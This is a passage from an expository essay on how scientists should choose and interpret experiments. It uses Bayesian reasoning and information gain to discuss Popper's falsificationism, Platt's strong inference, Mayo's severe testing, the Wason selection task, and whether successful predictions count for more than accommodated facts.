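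A test whose failure would count against a hypothesis must therefore count for it when it succeeds. The two posteriors average out to the prior, so if one is below it, the other must be above it. For the same reason, no result can support a hypothesis if no result could count against it. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the *Cautio Criminalis* of 1631, in which Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches, described how their accusers reasoned. They took an evil life as proof of a woman's guilt, but also a good life, because witches try to appear virtuous. They took fear in prison as proof, and also the absence of fear. Someone who followed a single case would have heard only half of this argument, and could have missed that the opposite behavior would also have been taken as proof. Yudkowsky says scientists write down their predictions in advance to avoid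 this problem.

It also follows that nobody can expect evidence to raise or lower their confidence on average. The person who starts at 0.9 can think the result will probably raise her confidence slightly, but if she expected to be more confident on average, she ought to be more confident already. Yudkowsky concludes that people can seek evidence to test a theory but not to confirm it.

Metodiev and colleagues work out a case that is like deciding whether a coin is fair or has some unknown bias. If the analyst starts by thinking the two equally likely and the coin then comes up heads five times in a row, the probability that it is biased rises from 50% to 84%. The next toss has an 80% chance of being heads, which would raise that probability by about 6 points, and a 20% chance of being tails, which would lower it by about 24 points. The expected change is therefore zero, and it is also zero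 over the next 100 billion tosses.

Before an experiment, the average of the beliefs a person might hold afterwards, weighted by their probability, is her present belief. Bayesian Spectacles' blog post *A Brief Test of Your Bayesian Intuition* sets a puzzle about this, and most of the Bayesians who tried it got it wrong. The puzzle amounts to this: someone who began with no idea about a coin has seen one head and one tail, and must say what she expects to believe after two more tosses. Many people answer that she should expect to be surer that the coin is roughly fair, because on average she will see one more head and one more tail. But there is a 30% chance of two heads and a 30% chance of two tails, which would shift her beliefs in opposite directions. She can expect to learn something from the tosses without knowing which way they will move her.

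The rule applies only to a person's own beliefs. *Information Validates the Prior* (2021), an economics paper, proves that under certain conditions Anne expects a more informative experiment to bring Bob's belief closer to her own prior. For example, Marshall was 80% sure of the hypothesis and gave himself a 74% chance of falling ill, which would raise his colleague's belief from 20% to 69%. If he stayed well, it would fall to 3%. So Marshall could expect his colleague's belief to rise to about 52% on average. The colleague gave the illness only a 26% chance and could expect Marshall's belief to fall from 80% to about 48% on average. Each could therefore reasonably want the experiment done, expecting it to move the other's belief towards their own.

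### When is a coin flip the best experiment?

Norvig's advice is exactly right for a decisive test with two outcomes, meaning a test in which each hypothesis fixes which outcome will happen. Learning the outcome is then the same as learning which hypothesis is true, so the expected information gain equals the entropy of the outcome. The gain is highest, at 1 bit, when the two outcomes are equally likely, and it falls slowly near that peak. It is 0.88 bits at odds of 70 to 30, 0.47 at 90 to 10, and 0.08 at 99 to 1.

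Few real tests are decisive. The general formula subtracts the part of the entropy that is only noise:

expected information gain = entropy of the outcome − average entropy the outcome would still have if one knew which hypothesis was true

This quantity is also called mutual information. Tossing a fair coin to find out whether a particle exists gives 1 − 1 = 0, because the coin is just as unpredictable to someone who already knows the answer.

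The next example uses the unreliable instrument from the previous section, and the hypothesis again has a prior of 0.9. The predicted outcome is certain if the hypothesis is true and the instrument works, and has a probability of 0.5 otherwise.

| Chance that the instrument works | Chance that the prediction succeeds | Expected information gain about the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 0.19 bits |
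| 60% | 77% | 0.03 bits |
| 10% | 55% | 0.0007 bits |

As the instrument gets less reliable, the result gets closer to a coin flip, and the expected information about the hypothesis falls by a factor of nearly 300. If the hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.9 and the instrument certainly works, a failed prediction yields 3.32 bits about the hypothesis. If the instrument has a 60% chance of working, the same failure yields 0.09 bits about the hypothesis and 0.69 about the instrument. Averaged over success and failure, no test can yield more than 0.47 bits about this hypothesis, which is its entropy at that prior. A funder who wants to test the hypothesis should pay for a better instrument, even though that makes the result easier to guess.

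The 50-50 rule can hold even when measurements are noisy. Gross and Bergstrom describe a test of two claims in which the measurements scatter by the same amount whichever claim is true, and an investigator expects to learn most when she gives the claims equal credence. They attribute this to the symmetry of their example. The test worked through above is not symmetrical, because it never misses a true hypothesis but wrongly favours a false one a fifth of the time. Its expected gain is greatest, at 0.62 bits, when the hypothesis has a prior of 56%, which gives the prediction a 65% chance of success. At a prior of 37.5% the prediction would have an even chance of success, but the expected gain would be only 0.55 bits. The outcome is noisy only if the hypothesis is false, so the expected gain is greatest when the hypothesis is somewhat more likely to be true than false.

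The rule also fails when there are more than two possible outcomes. Suppose that one of 16 coins is counterfeit and may be either heavier or lighter than the rest. Weighing eight coins against the other eight on a balance gives 1 bit of information, since either side is equally likely to go down. Weighing five against five and leaving six aside is better. The balance can then tip left, tip right or stay level, with probabilities of 5/16, 5/16 and 6/16, and the expected gain is 1.58 bits.

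A failed prediction can also be more informative when there are many hypotheses. In the worked example, failure showed only that the hypothesis was false. Suppose eight rival hypotheses share the remaining 10% equally, and the unexpected observation also shows which of them is true. Each rival had a prior of 1.25%, so the gain is 6.32 bits instead of 3.32, and the extra 3 bits come from identifying the true rival.

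These calculations depend on which hypotheses are listed. Wang and colleagues object that a person who has already seen a great deal of data barely changes their beliefs after one more observation, so information gain can miss a discovery. Their example is the J particle, found in 1974 by Samuel Ting and his colleagues, which lasted far longer than similar particles. One odd lifetime, they argue, would hardly change physicists' beliefs about particle lifetimes. That is true if the hypotheses are about lifetimes. Knuteson instead considered whether physicists expected evidence that quarks were real. He put the probability at about 1%, and so credited the same discovery with the equivalent of 6.6 bits. A funder who leaves a possibility off the list can badly underrate an experiment that would reveal it.

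## Should experiments try to refute the hypothesis?

Someone who is already 90% sure of a hypothesis can learn nearly fifty times as much from one failed prediction as from one successful one. This may suggest that scientists should spend their time trying to make predictions fail. Karl Popper made this a rule of scientific method in 1934. He thought that the orbit of Uranus had at first sight refuted Newton's law.

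### Popper's argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. No number of successful predictions can prove a universal claim. Someone who has seen a thousand white swans has not proved that all swans are white, because the next one might be black.
2. A single counterexample contradicts a universal claim. One black swan is enough.
3. Scientists should therefore test a hypothesis by trying to refute it.

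*Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (Popper, 1959) describes how scientists should try to refute a new theory. They deduce predictions from it and other accepted statements, then pick out those that the current theory contradicts. If the predictions succeed, the new theory passes for now. If they fail, the failure falsifies it. Popper called a theory "corroborated" if it had withstood severe tests and no better theory had replaced it.

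The first premise is logically correct, but it doesn't support Popper's further claim that successful predictions can't make a theory even probable. Suppose someone gives a probability of 1% to the claim that all swans are white and 99% to a rival claim that 90% of them are. Each swan they observe is certain to be white under the first claim and has a 90% chance of being white under the rival. After 44 white swans in a row, the probability that all swans are white has risen to 51%, and after 100 it is 99.7%. It never reaches 100%, so Popper's premise stands, but the successful predictions have made the theory much more probable.

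Popper argued that a law covering infinitely many cases has a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. Bayesians reply that nobody has to start at zero, and that a person who does has rejected the law before looking at any evidence. Popper's position also makes it hard to explain why engineers should rely on well-tested theories, because it implies that passing tests gives no reason to expect a theory to hold in the future.

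The second premise is true of universal claims, but many hypotheses are of other kinds. One observation can establish that there is a planet beyond Uranus, but finding one patch of sky empty cannot refute it, so an astronomer who wants to know whether the planet exists should try to find it. Other hypotheses only make an outcome likely. If Barry Marshall had stayed well after swallowing his bacteria, that would have been strong evidence against his hypothesis but would not have contradicted it. Popper knew of this difficulty and thought that scientists had to agree on a convention for when to reject a statement about probabilities.

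### One failure is rarely enough

Even a universal claim is hard to refute, because scientists need auxiliary assumptions to derive a prediction from it, and any of those may be false. Popper accepted that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced", because someone can always say that the experiment was unreliable or that the discrepancy will disappear as understanding improves. Defenders of Newton used both arguments against Einstein. Popper replied that scientists should agree not to argue this way, much as chess players agree to the rules of chess. He thought that people who insist on strict disproof will never learn from experience how wrong they are.

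Popper held that a few stray observations do not falsify a theory, and that scientists should reject it only when they find a reproducible effect that contradicts it. He also held that they may add an auxiliary assumption to save a theory only if the theory then rules out more than it did before. Le Verrier's proposal that an unseen planet disturbed the orbit of Uranus meets this standard because astronomers could use it to work out where to look. His later proposal of a planet called Vulcan, to explain the orbit of Mercury, also meets it, although nobody found that planet. The rule ensures that an added assumption can be tested, but scientists can't use it to determine in advance which assumptions will succeed.

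Popper's rule against saving a theory with untestable assumptions is difficult to apply, as his own example shows. Physicists had looked for an effect of the Earth's motion on the speed of light and found none. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz suggested that moving objects shrink slightly in the direction of motion, by just enough to hide the effect. Popper wrote that this assumption had no falsifiable consequences. But in 1932 Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike published a test of it. Their experiment should have shown an effect if shrinking were the only change caused by motion, and they found none.

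Probability theory justifies the rule about reproducible effects and also improves it. In the example of the unreliable instrument, one failed prediction lowered the probability of the hypothesis from 90% to 78%. If the researcher repeats the experiment with the same instrument and it fails again, the probability stays at 78%, because a broken instrument would explain both failures. If she uses a different instrument, also with a 60% chance of working, a second failure lowers the probability to 59%, and a third failure with a third instrument lowers it to 37%. A reproducible failure is therefore much stronger evidence when the repetitions do not depend on the same doubtful assumption.

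Popper's premises don't fully support his conclusion that experiments should try to refute the hypothesis. The same experiment can be an attempt both to refute a hypothesis and to confirm it, since one result would count against the hypothesis and another would count for it. His advice is more useful as a guard against choosing tests that a hypothesis would pass whether or not it was true. Popper also wanted scientists to welcome unfavorable results. He said that he and others who shared his attitude would hail a falsifying experiment as a success, even one that counted against their own latest theories, because it opened up new experiences.

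### Excluding rivals

A scientist who follows Popper's advice with only one hypothesis has to attack her own idea, which few people enjoy. The biophysicist John Platt thought that she should start with several. Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, asked why molecular biology and high-energy physics were moving so much faster than other fields, and concluded that the main reason was a method their scientists used every day:

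1. Think of alternative hypotheses.
2. Design an experiment whose possible outcomes will each exclude one or more of them, as nearly as possible.
3. Carry out the experiment so that the result is clean.
4. Repeat the procedure with the hypotheses that remain.

One of his examples is the question of whether the two strands of DNA stay together or separate when a cell divides. Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl marked DNA with isotopes of different density and showed that the strands separate. In another example, physicists wanted to know whether certain particle reactions are symmetric between left and right. Three of them thought of an experiment over supper, had rearranged their apparatus by midnight, and saw by 4 a.m. that the reactions are not symmetric.

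Platt took the idea of using several hypotheses from the geologist T. C. Chamberlin, who had warned in the 1890s that a scientist with a single explanation comes to love it as a parent loves a child, and forces the facts to fit it. Platt wrote that having several hypotheses turns a quarrel between people into a conflict between ideas.

Platt's evidence that the method produces fast progress is weak. He chose fields that had succeeded and did not look for fields where scientists had used the method without success. Molecular biology may have been advancing quickly because its questions had just become answerable. Platt considered this explanation and called it important but inadequate, without comparing it with his own.

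Oaksford and Chater's *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (1994) describes the Bayesian theory of choosing experiments as a formal version of Platt's intuition that the best experiments are those for which the hypotheses predict different outcomes. Suppose there are eight equally likely hypotheses, one of which is true. A decisive test of one hypothesis gives 0.54 bits of information on average, and finding the true one this way takes between four and five tests on average. A test that splits the hypotheses into two groups of four gives 1 bit, and three such tests always find the true one. Trying to refute a single favoured hypothesis is therefore a slow way to search, even when every test is decisive.

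Platt's method also assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list. If it is not, the procedure can eliminate every hypothesis except a false one. And most experiments are too noisy to rule out any hypothesis outright, though Bayesians can still use a noisy result to update the probabilities of all the hypotheses.

Platt suggested a question to ask on hearing any theory: "But sir, what experiment could disprove your hypothesis?" He almost thought government agencies could use it to choose whom to fund, and he preferred a scientist with alternative hypotheses and crucial experiments to one who wanted to do a survey. Funding on this basis would favour well-formed questions, but surveys often give scientists the hypotheses that they later exclude.

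### Would the test have found the mistake?

Since the 1990s the philosopher Deborah Mayo has developed another version of Popper's idea, called severe testing. She argues that a result supports a hypothesis only if the hypothesis has passed a test that would probably have exposed it if it were false. The test's severity is the probability that it would have given a less favourable result if the hypothesis were false. With the invented figures, a volunteer has a 10% chance of falling ill if Marshall is wrong, so if the volunteer does fall ill, the hypothesis passes with a severity of 90%. If the prediction had been that the volunteer would have a stomach ache in the next five years, the severity would have been close to zero.

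Unlike Popper, Mayo allows that a hypothesis earns positive support by passing a severe test. She also considers how researchers reached a result. Suppose a single analysis has a 5% chance of finding an effect that isn't there. A researcher who tries 20 independent analyses and reports the best one has a 64% chance of finding at least one such effect, so the severity of the whole procedure is only 36%. This explains what is wrong with the psychology papers that Andrew Gelman criticised.

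Bayesians agree that a result means little if it would probably have happened even if the hypothesis were false, but they object that severity leaves out the prior. Someone who thinks Marshall's hypothesis has only a 1% chance of being true should raise this to about 8% when the volunteer falls ill, although the hypothesis has passed a test with 90% severity. Mayo replies that severity describes how well a test has probed a hypothesis, and that scientific hypotheses are not drawn at random from a pool in which a known share are true. This is a fair reply when nobody has grounds for a prior. But a funder or a doctor has to decide whether to act on the hypothesis, and that decision depends on whether its probability is 8% or 80%.

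A second difficulty is that a hypothesis can be false in many ways. Marshall's illness could have come from something else in the broth he drank, and a test that was good at ruling out chance illness might do nothing to rule that out. Giving a single probability of illness if the hypothesis is false requires deciding how likely each alternative is, which brings priors back in. Mayo avoids this by testing for one possible mistake at a time. Marshall could have done that by giving another volunteer the broth without the bacteria.

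### Do people look for refutations?

In the 1960s the psychologist Peter Wason devised the selection task, a laboratory test of whether people think as Popper recommended. Participants see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are given the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and they choose the cards they need to turn over to find out whether it is true. The logical answer is A and 7, because only a card with a vowel and an odd number would break the rule. Oaksford and Chater quote figures in which 4% of people chose those two cards, 46% chose A and 2, and 33% chose only A.

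Psychologists often took this as a sign of confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987) argued in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that much of the behaviour is better described as a positive test strategy, in which people look at cases where they expect to find the property that interests them, or where they know it is present. This strategy can be the best way to find out that a hypothesis is wrong.

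In another of Wason's tasks, an experimenter has a rule in mind for sets of three numbers and says that 2, 4, 6 fits it. Participants propose other sets and learn whether they fit. Many guess that the numbers must go up by two, and try sets such as 6, 8, 10. The real rule is that the numbers increase, so these sets always fit and people become confident in a wrong answer. They could discover the mistake only by trying a set they expected not to fit, such as 2, 4, 7. But if the real rule were "consecutive even numbers", their guess would be too broad, and only a positive test (a set they expected to fit), such as 1, 3, 5, could reveal the mistake.

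Scientists don't know in advance which situation they are in, but Klayman and Ha point out that they often know whether the property is rare. Suppose 100 people in a population of 10,000 have a disease, and a researcher thinks that exactly those people have a certain risk factor. In fact, 100 people have the factor, but only 40 of them have the disease. If she examines someone with the factor, she has a 60% chance of finding a healthy person and refuting her hypothesis. If she examines someone without it, she has only a 0.6% chance of finding one of the other 60 patients. In this case, positive tests are the better way to pursue Popper's aim of refuting the hypothesis.

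### Choosing cards by expected information

Oaksford and Chater applied this reasoning to the selection task. They dropped the assumption that a useful card must be able to refute the rule, and calculated how much information about the rule each card should yield. In their everyday example, the hypothesis is that eating tripe makes people sick, and the rival hypothesis is that it makes no difference.

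Suppose, with invented figures, that the two hypotheses are equally likely, that 10% of people have eaten tripe, and that 10% of those who have not eaten it feel sick anyway. In 1,000 people, 100 have eaten tripe, and 90 of the other 900 feel sick. If the hypothesis is true, all 100 tripe eaters also feel sick, so 100 of the 190 sick people have eaten tripe. If it is false, only 10 tripe eaters feel sick, so 10 of the 100 sick people have eaten it.

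| Whom to ask | Chance of this answer if the hypothesis is true | Chance if it is false | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who ate tripe | Feels sick: 100% | 10% | 0.76 bits |
| Someone who feels sick | Ate tripe: 53% | 10% | 0.16 bits |
| Someone who feels well | Ate tripe: 0% | 10% | 0.05 bits |
| Someone who avoided tripe | Feels sick: 10% | 10% | 0 bits |

Someone who feels well corresponds to the 7 card and is the only person besides the tripe eater who could refute the hypothesis. But there is only a 5% chance that this person ate tripe, and if they didn't, the probability of the hypothesis rises only from 50% to 53%. A sick person cannot refute the hypothesis, but learning whether they ate tripe will either raise its probability to 84% or lower it to 34%. On average, asking the sick person provides three times as much information as asking the well one.

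The advantage depends on rarity. If half of all people had eaten tripe and half of the others felt sick anyway, asking a sick person would yield 0.02 bits and asking a well person 0.31 bits. Searching for refuting cases would then be a much better strategy.

The order in the table matches how often people choose each card. In 34 versions of the selection task, with 845 participants, Oaksford and Chater found that on average 89% chose the card corresponding to the tripe eater, 62% the sick person, 25% the well person and 16% the tripe avoider. They concluded that people may be behaving sensibly for a world in which most properties are rare.

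Vowels and even numbers are not especially rare, so the explanation works only if people bring habits from everyday life into the laboratory. If the rule is only about the four cards on the table, turning over the 2 card is useless, because nothing on its back could break the rule. Jonathan Evans and David Over also objected that the account used the wrong standard of reasoning and could not fit some of the data. Donald Laming argued that a correct Bayesian analysis agrees with logic. In *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996), Oaksford and Chater answered that an equivalent measure removes Evans and Over's first objection and that a modified model fits the data. Their later review, *Optimal data selection*, argues that a revised version is still the best account of the task.

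People can look for violations when that is their job. In an experiment by Kris Kirby, which Oaksford and Chater describe, participants had to check for under-age drinkers in a bar. About 91% checked the person drinking beer and 86% checked the 19-year-old, but only 7% checked the 22-year-old. Catching an offender is a different goal from learning whether a general claim is true, and the best cases to examine are different.

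### What scientists do with a failure

Klayman and Ha distinguish two habits that psychologists had often both called confirmation bias: looking for positive cases, which is a way of choosing tests, and refusing to accept a failed prediction, which is a way of treating results. The second does much more harm. If a researcher thinks tripe makes people feel unwell and questions only tripe eaters, she runs the test most likely to refute her hypothesis. But if she meets a tripe eater who feels well and decides that he must be lying about the tripe, no choice of test will help her.

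Baker (1994) notes in the master's thesis *How Scientists Reason* that volunteers in science-like tasks often ignored findings that contradicted their hypotheses, although other research had found that people focus on the unexpected. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar built one such task, a simulated genetics laboratory. Students who kept looking for support for their first hypothesis never discovered how the genes worked, Global Cognition reports.

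Dunbar's *How scientists think* describes a year he spent in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university, where he recorded the weekly meetings. He and his student Baker analysed four meetings of one laboratory, at which scientists presented results from 70 experimental conditions. The scientists had expected 22 of the results and were surprised by 18. The other 30 came from exploratory work in which they had made no prediction, so Platt's question would have had no answer for much of this successful laboratory's work.

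The surprises got far more attention. Other members of the laboratory had 176 exchanges about the 18 unexpected findings, roughly ten each, and 23 about the 22 expected ones, roughly one each. Ten of the surprises went against the scientists' hypotheses, and eight of those ten led someone to propose a new hypothesis. Dunbar saw little attempt to explain the surprises away, although the scientists tended to ignore a surprise that came early in a project and affected only an auxiliary assumption. He had chosen this laboratory because it had plenty of both expected and unexpected results, so the proportions may not be typical.

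A more familiar account of Dunbar's research is less flattering. The Wilson Quarterly's *Better Science Through Failure*, summarising an article in *Wired*, reports that more than half of the experiments gave unexpected results and that the researchers almost always blamed mistakes, even when the anomaly came back. Times Higher Education reports the same figure, from recordings made over six years. Dunbar's chapter is better evidence than a summary of a magazine article because it gives his own counts, but it covers four meetings, and the later recordings may have differed. Blaming a mistake is also reasonable at first, as long as someone then repeats the experiment in a way that the suspected mistake could not spoil.

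## Does a successful prediction count for more when it was unexpected?

A prediction can be surprising even when it succeeds, if only the scientist who made it expected the result. Many scientists and philosophers have thought that this kind of success is the best evidence a hypothesis can have.

Bayes's theorem gives a reason to count a successful prediction for more when it was unexpected. Suppose a hypothesis has a prior of 0.1 and makes an outcome certain. In 100 such cases, the hypothesis is true in 10, and the outcome happens in all 10. If the outcome would have been improbable were the hypothesis false, it happens in few of the other 90 cases, so observing it gives the hypothesis a higher posterior.

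- If the outcome had a probability of 0.9 anyway, it happens in all 10 of those cases and in 81 of the other 90. The posterior is 10/91, or 0.11.
- If the outcome would otherwise have had a probability of 0.05, it happens in the same 10 cases and in 4.5 of the other 90. The posterior is 10/14.5, or 0.69.

The first prediction resembles an example in *Do people prefer prediction over accommodation?* (Strittmatter, Dewitt and Lagnado, 2023), that someone who watches a busy road for hours will see at least one red car. This would come true under almost any theory of traffic. The second is what Popper called a risky prediction. He wrote in 1963 that a successful prediction should count in a theory's favour only if, without the theory, we would have expected something incompatible with the theory. He thought Einstein had taken such a risk with his prediction about starlight, but that the followers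 of Marx and Freud had not, because they could adjust their explanations to fit whatever happened.

The outcome needs to be surprising under the rival hypotheses, but it can still be likely overall. If the hypothesis had started with a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.1, the second outcome would have had a 90.5% chance, yet it would still have multiplied the odds on the hypothesis by 20, from 9 to 1 up to 180 to 1.

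A new rival hypothesis can also weaken the support that an old success gives a theory. Suppose someone points out that a second hypothesis, also with a prior of 0.1, makes the outcome certain too. Out of 100 cases, the outcome now happens in 24, made up of 10 under each hypothesis and 5% of the remaining 80. Each hypothesis therefore has a posterior of only 10/24, or about 42%.

### Does it matter which came first?

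These calculations give the same answer whether the scientist thought of the hypothesis before or after seeing the result, though many people feel that the order should matter. Fitting a theory to facts already known is called accommodation. Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a theory more if the theory's author predicted it than if they accommodated it.

William Whewell, a predictivist, held that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied in 1843 that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar", and found it strange that scientific thinkers gave them so much weight. In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary", but he explained why it seems real. Someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the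 data usually has some other reason for it, while someone who makes one up to fit the data may have none.

Keynes's point is about prior probabilities. Suppose two hypotheses each make an outcome certain, and the outcome has a probability of 0.05 if the hypothesis is false. Observing the outcome raises a hypothesis with good theoretical grounds and a prior of 0.1 to 0.69. It raises a hypothesis invented to fit the result, with a prior of 0.001, to only 0.02. The difference comes from the priors, not from when the outcome was observed.

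*Accommodation, Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (Howson, 1988) opens with a puzzle from the philosopher Carl Hempel. Johann Balmer found a formula for the wavelengths of some of the light that hydrogen gives off. The formula also gave wavelengths he did not know about, and later measurements agreed with it. Hempel asked, in effect, whether the formula would be less credible if physicists had measured all the wavelengths before Balmer started. It is hard to see why it would be, since the formula and the measurements would be the same.

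Few philosophers now defend strong predictivism, the view that a successful prediction counts for more in itself. Many more accept weak predictivism, which holds that a successful prediction is a sign of something else that makes a theory credible. They disagree about what that something else is and when a successful prediction is a useful sign of it.

### Three kinds of novelty

Predictivists also have to say what makes a prediction novel. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, traces three answers.

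A result is temporally novel if nobody knew it when the theorist proposed the theory. Popper and, at first, Imre Lakatos defined novelty this way, and Lakatos judged whole research programmes by their novel predictions. But if this kind of novelty counts in a theory's favour, the theory would be weaker if a stranger had made the same observation a week before it was proposed and told nobody, which is odd.

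**Use-novelty.** A result is now usually defined as novel if the theorist did not use it to build the theory, even if everyone already knew it. Critics object that a theory's standing should not depend on what its author was thinking. The philosopher John Worrall avoids this objection by asking whether the theorist needed the result to build the theory, even if they did use it.

A result is novel relative to rivals if no existing rival theory implies it. This definition comes closest to the Bayesian reason for giving unexpected predictions more weight, but it credits only the first theory to imply the result. The result also supports any later theory that implies it without adjustment.

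### A hundred coin tosses

The best-known argument for weak predictivism uses a person who writes down the results of 100 coin tosses in advance and gets the first 99 right. *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) compares this person with a second one, who watches the 99 tosses, reads them back and then says that the hundredth will be heads. Both people have then given a full list of 100 results, with the first 99 correct. Yet the people Maher asked gave the first person's forecast for the hundredth toss a probability close to 1 and the second person's a probability of about a half.

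The arithmetic supports them. Suppose that only one person in a billion can foresee coin tosses. The chance of guessing 99 in a row is far smaller than that, so after 99 successes the odds that the first person has a reliable method are about 630 billion billion to one. The second person would have matched the 99 tosses whether or not he could foresee them, so the chance that he can is still one in a billion. In Maher's account, a successful prediction is evidence that the predictor has a reliable method, and a reliable method makes the next prediction credible. He says explicitly that this works only while we are unsure about the method. If we already know that someone is guessing, we learn nothing about the hundredth toss from 99 successes.

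Howson and Allan Franklin objected in 1991 that we know only the results of the coin-tosser's method, whereas a scientist publishes a theory that others can read. If the theory implies the evidence, it does so whether or not its author had seen the evidence first. Howson repeated the argument in *Reply to Hudson* (2007). Maher replied in *Howson and Franklin on prediction* that predicted evidence typically does confirm more. Both can be right, depending on how much the reader knows. A chemist who has followed every step of a theory's derivation learns little from finding out when its author saw the data, but one who has to take part of the derivation on trust learns more.

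Another objection, raised by Howson, is that if enough computers print different sequences, one of them is certain to match all 99 tosses, but it will be no better than the others at predicting the hundredth. For ten tosses, 1,024 computers would be enough. So the value of a success depends on how many people were trying, which is often hard to find out.

Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads. Both people then say that the hundredth toss will follow the pattern, and hardly anyone trusts one more than the other. Lange concluded that prediction was never the source of the difference in trust in Maher's version. The tosses in that version look random, so the predictor's success is the only sign that anything ties them together, whereas no such sign is needed when the pattern is obvious.

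### Can a theory draw support from the facts it was built on?

The philosopher Ronald Giere went further than Maher and argued that facts used in building a theory cannot support it at all, because they had no chance of refuting it. Howson replied with a counterexample. Someone draws a ticket from an urn that holds an unknown mixture of black and white tickets, notes its colour, puts it back and repeats this 1,000 times. If 600 of the draws are black, she proposes that about 60% of the tickets are black, give or take three percentage points. She took this hypothesis straight from the data, and the data support it very well. In a simpler version, she tips out all the balls in an urn and counts them, and the count proves the hypothesis she based on it.

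The counterexample defeats Giere's claim, but Worrall drew a useful point from it. The draws support the figure of 60% for anyone who already accepts that they were random. They don't support the assumption of randomness itself, because it could have been kept whatever proportion had turned up. Similarly, when a theorist uses facts to set an adjustable number in a theory, those facts support the adjusted version only if something else supports the theory.

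Mercury's orbit illustrates this distinction. Le Verrier proposed a planet, Vulcan, to explain the orbit's slight excess motion, but astronomers never found it. They could also explain the motion by a cloud of dust near the Sun, choosing whatever density gave the right answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that general relativity and the dust theory each have a prior probability of 10%. General relativity implies an excess of 43 arcseconds a century, a figure nobody can adjust. The dust theory allows any whole number from 1 to 100, all equally probable. The other explanations share the remaining 80%, and under each of them the chance of 43 is also 1%.

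| | Cases out of 10,000 | Cases in which the excess is 43 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| General relativity | 1,000 | 1,000 | 92% |
| Dust of some density | 1,000 | 10 | 0.9% |
| Other explanations | 8,000 | 80 | 7% |

The dust theory has fallen from 10% to 0.9%. But the claim that there is a cloud of exactly the right density has risen from 0.1% to 0.9%, so Giere was wrong to say that accommodated facts give no support. Howson showed that when two theories start out equally probable, the one that needed no adjustment gains more, and that its advantage grows as the outcome becomes less probable. He added that a low prior probability can cancel this advantage, so a theory that predicts may still end up less credible than one that accommodates.

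Astronomers had known about the excess since 1859, so by 1915 its probability was 1, and evidence that is already certain cannot change any other probability. Howson's solution to this problem is to use the probabilities that physicists would have had if they had not known about the excess, as the table does. Estimating those probabilities takes some imagination, and two careful people could disagree about them.

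### Overfitting

Measurements contain errors, and a curve with enough bends can pass through every point on a graph, errors included. Such a curve will predict the next measurement badly. This is called overfitting. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation, or fitting a theory to data already known, is defective only when the method does not guard against overfitting.

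"Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting" (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) compares two imaginary scientists. Annie Accommodator builds a theory from a whole data set. Penny Predictor builds hers from the first part of the same data and then accurately predicts the rest. If we know nothing else about the two theories, Penny's is the safer choice, since an overfitted theory would probably have failed on the second part. If we can read both theories, we may be able to check for overfitting directly with a score devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting curve of a given type assigns to the data, minus the number of adjustable constants in that type of curve.

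Suppose the natural logarithm of the data's probability is −12 under a straight line with two constants and −9 under a wavy curve with six, which fits more closely. Subtracting the number of constants gives scores of −14 and −15, so we should expect the line to do better on new data. An extra constant improves the score only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable. Hitchcock and Sober argue that once we have both scores, it no longer matters who predicted what.

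Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, a survey of the debate, accept that the argument holds for curves but doubt that it extends much further. Akaike's score depends on assumptions that the score itself cannot test. It also requires counting the adjustable constants, and nobody knows how to do that for something like Newtonian mechanics. Theorists can still overfit in such cases. Chemists once held that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. When they found that some materials gain weight in burning, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. No formula detects this kind of patch, and the people who add it may be slower than others to notice the problem.

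Douglas and Magnus conclude that prediction has no value of its own but is a useful sign of several things. It suggests that a theory is not overfitted, turns up evidence nobody had connected with the theory before, and supports the background beliefs that led scientists to the theory. Someone who knew everything about a theory and its history would hardly need this sign, but working scientists never know that much.

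Syrjänen is less persuaded. He accepts that overfitting and similar faults are real but thinks that prediction has comparable faults, and that accommodating more data can often outweigh any small advantage prediction keeps. He also notes that many scientists compete to make successful predictions, so some false theories will succeed by luck. Douglas and Magnus discuss the example of Bode's law, an eighteenth-century formula for the planets' distances from the Sun. It gave roughly the right distances for Uranus and the asteroids, which astronomers had not yet found when it was proposed. But it put the next planet at about 39 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, and Neptune is at 30. The formula had no mechanism to explain it, so there had been little reason to expect a third success.

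### The spot, the eclipse and Mercury

In 1818 Augustin Fresnel entered a competition of the French Academy of Sciences with a theory that light is a wave. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, believed that light consists of particles. He worked out that Fresnel's theory implied a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a small round disc, which seemed absurd. François Arago, another judge, tried the experiment and found the spot.

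The Poisson spot is novel on all three definitions, at least as far as the judges knew. On the particle theory its probability was close to zero, so it should have been powerful evidence. Yet Worrall has argued that the Academy's report of 1819 made little of the spot, and that the judges cared more about the already well-known bright and dark fringes beside the shadow of a straight edge. Giere had read the episode differently. Douglas and Magnus do not find the judges' interest in the fringes surprising, because Fresnel had to fix only one number, the wavelength, and could then calculate the fringes precisely for any arrangement. If each measurement had a one-in-ten chance of agreeing by luck, and the measurements were independent, the chance of six agreeing would be one in a million. Several exact agreements with known facts can be as hard for a rival theory to explain as one surprising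 result.

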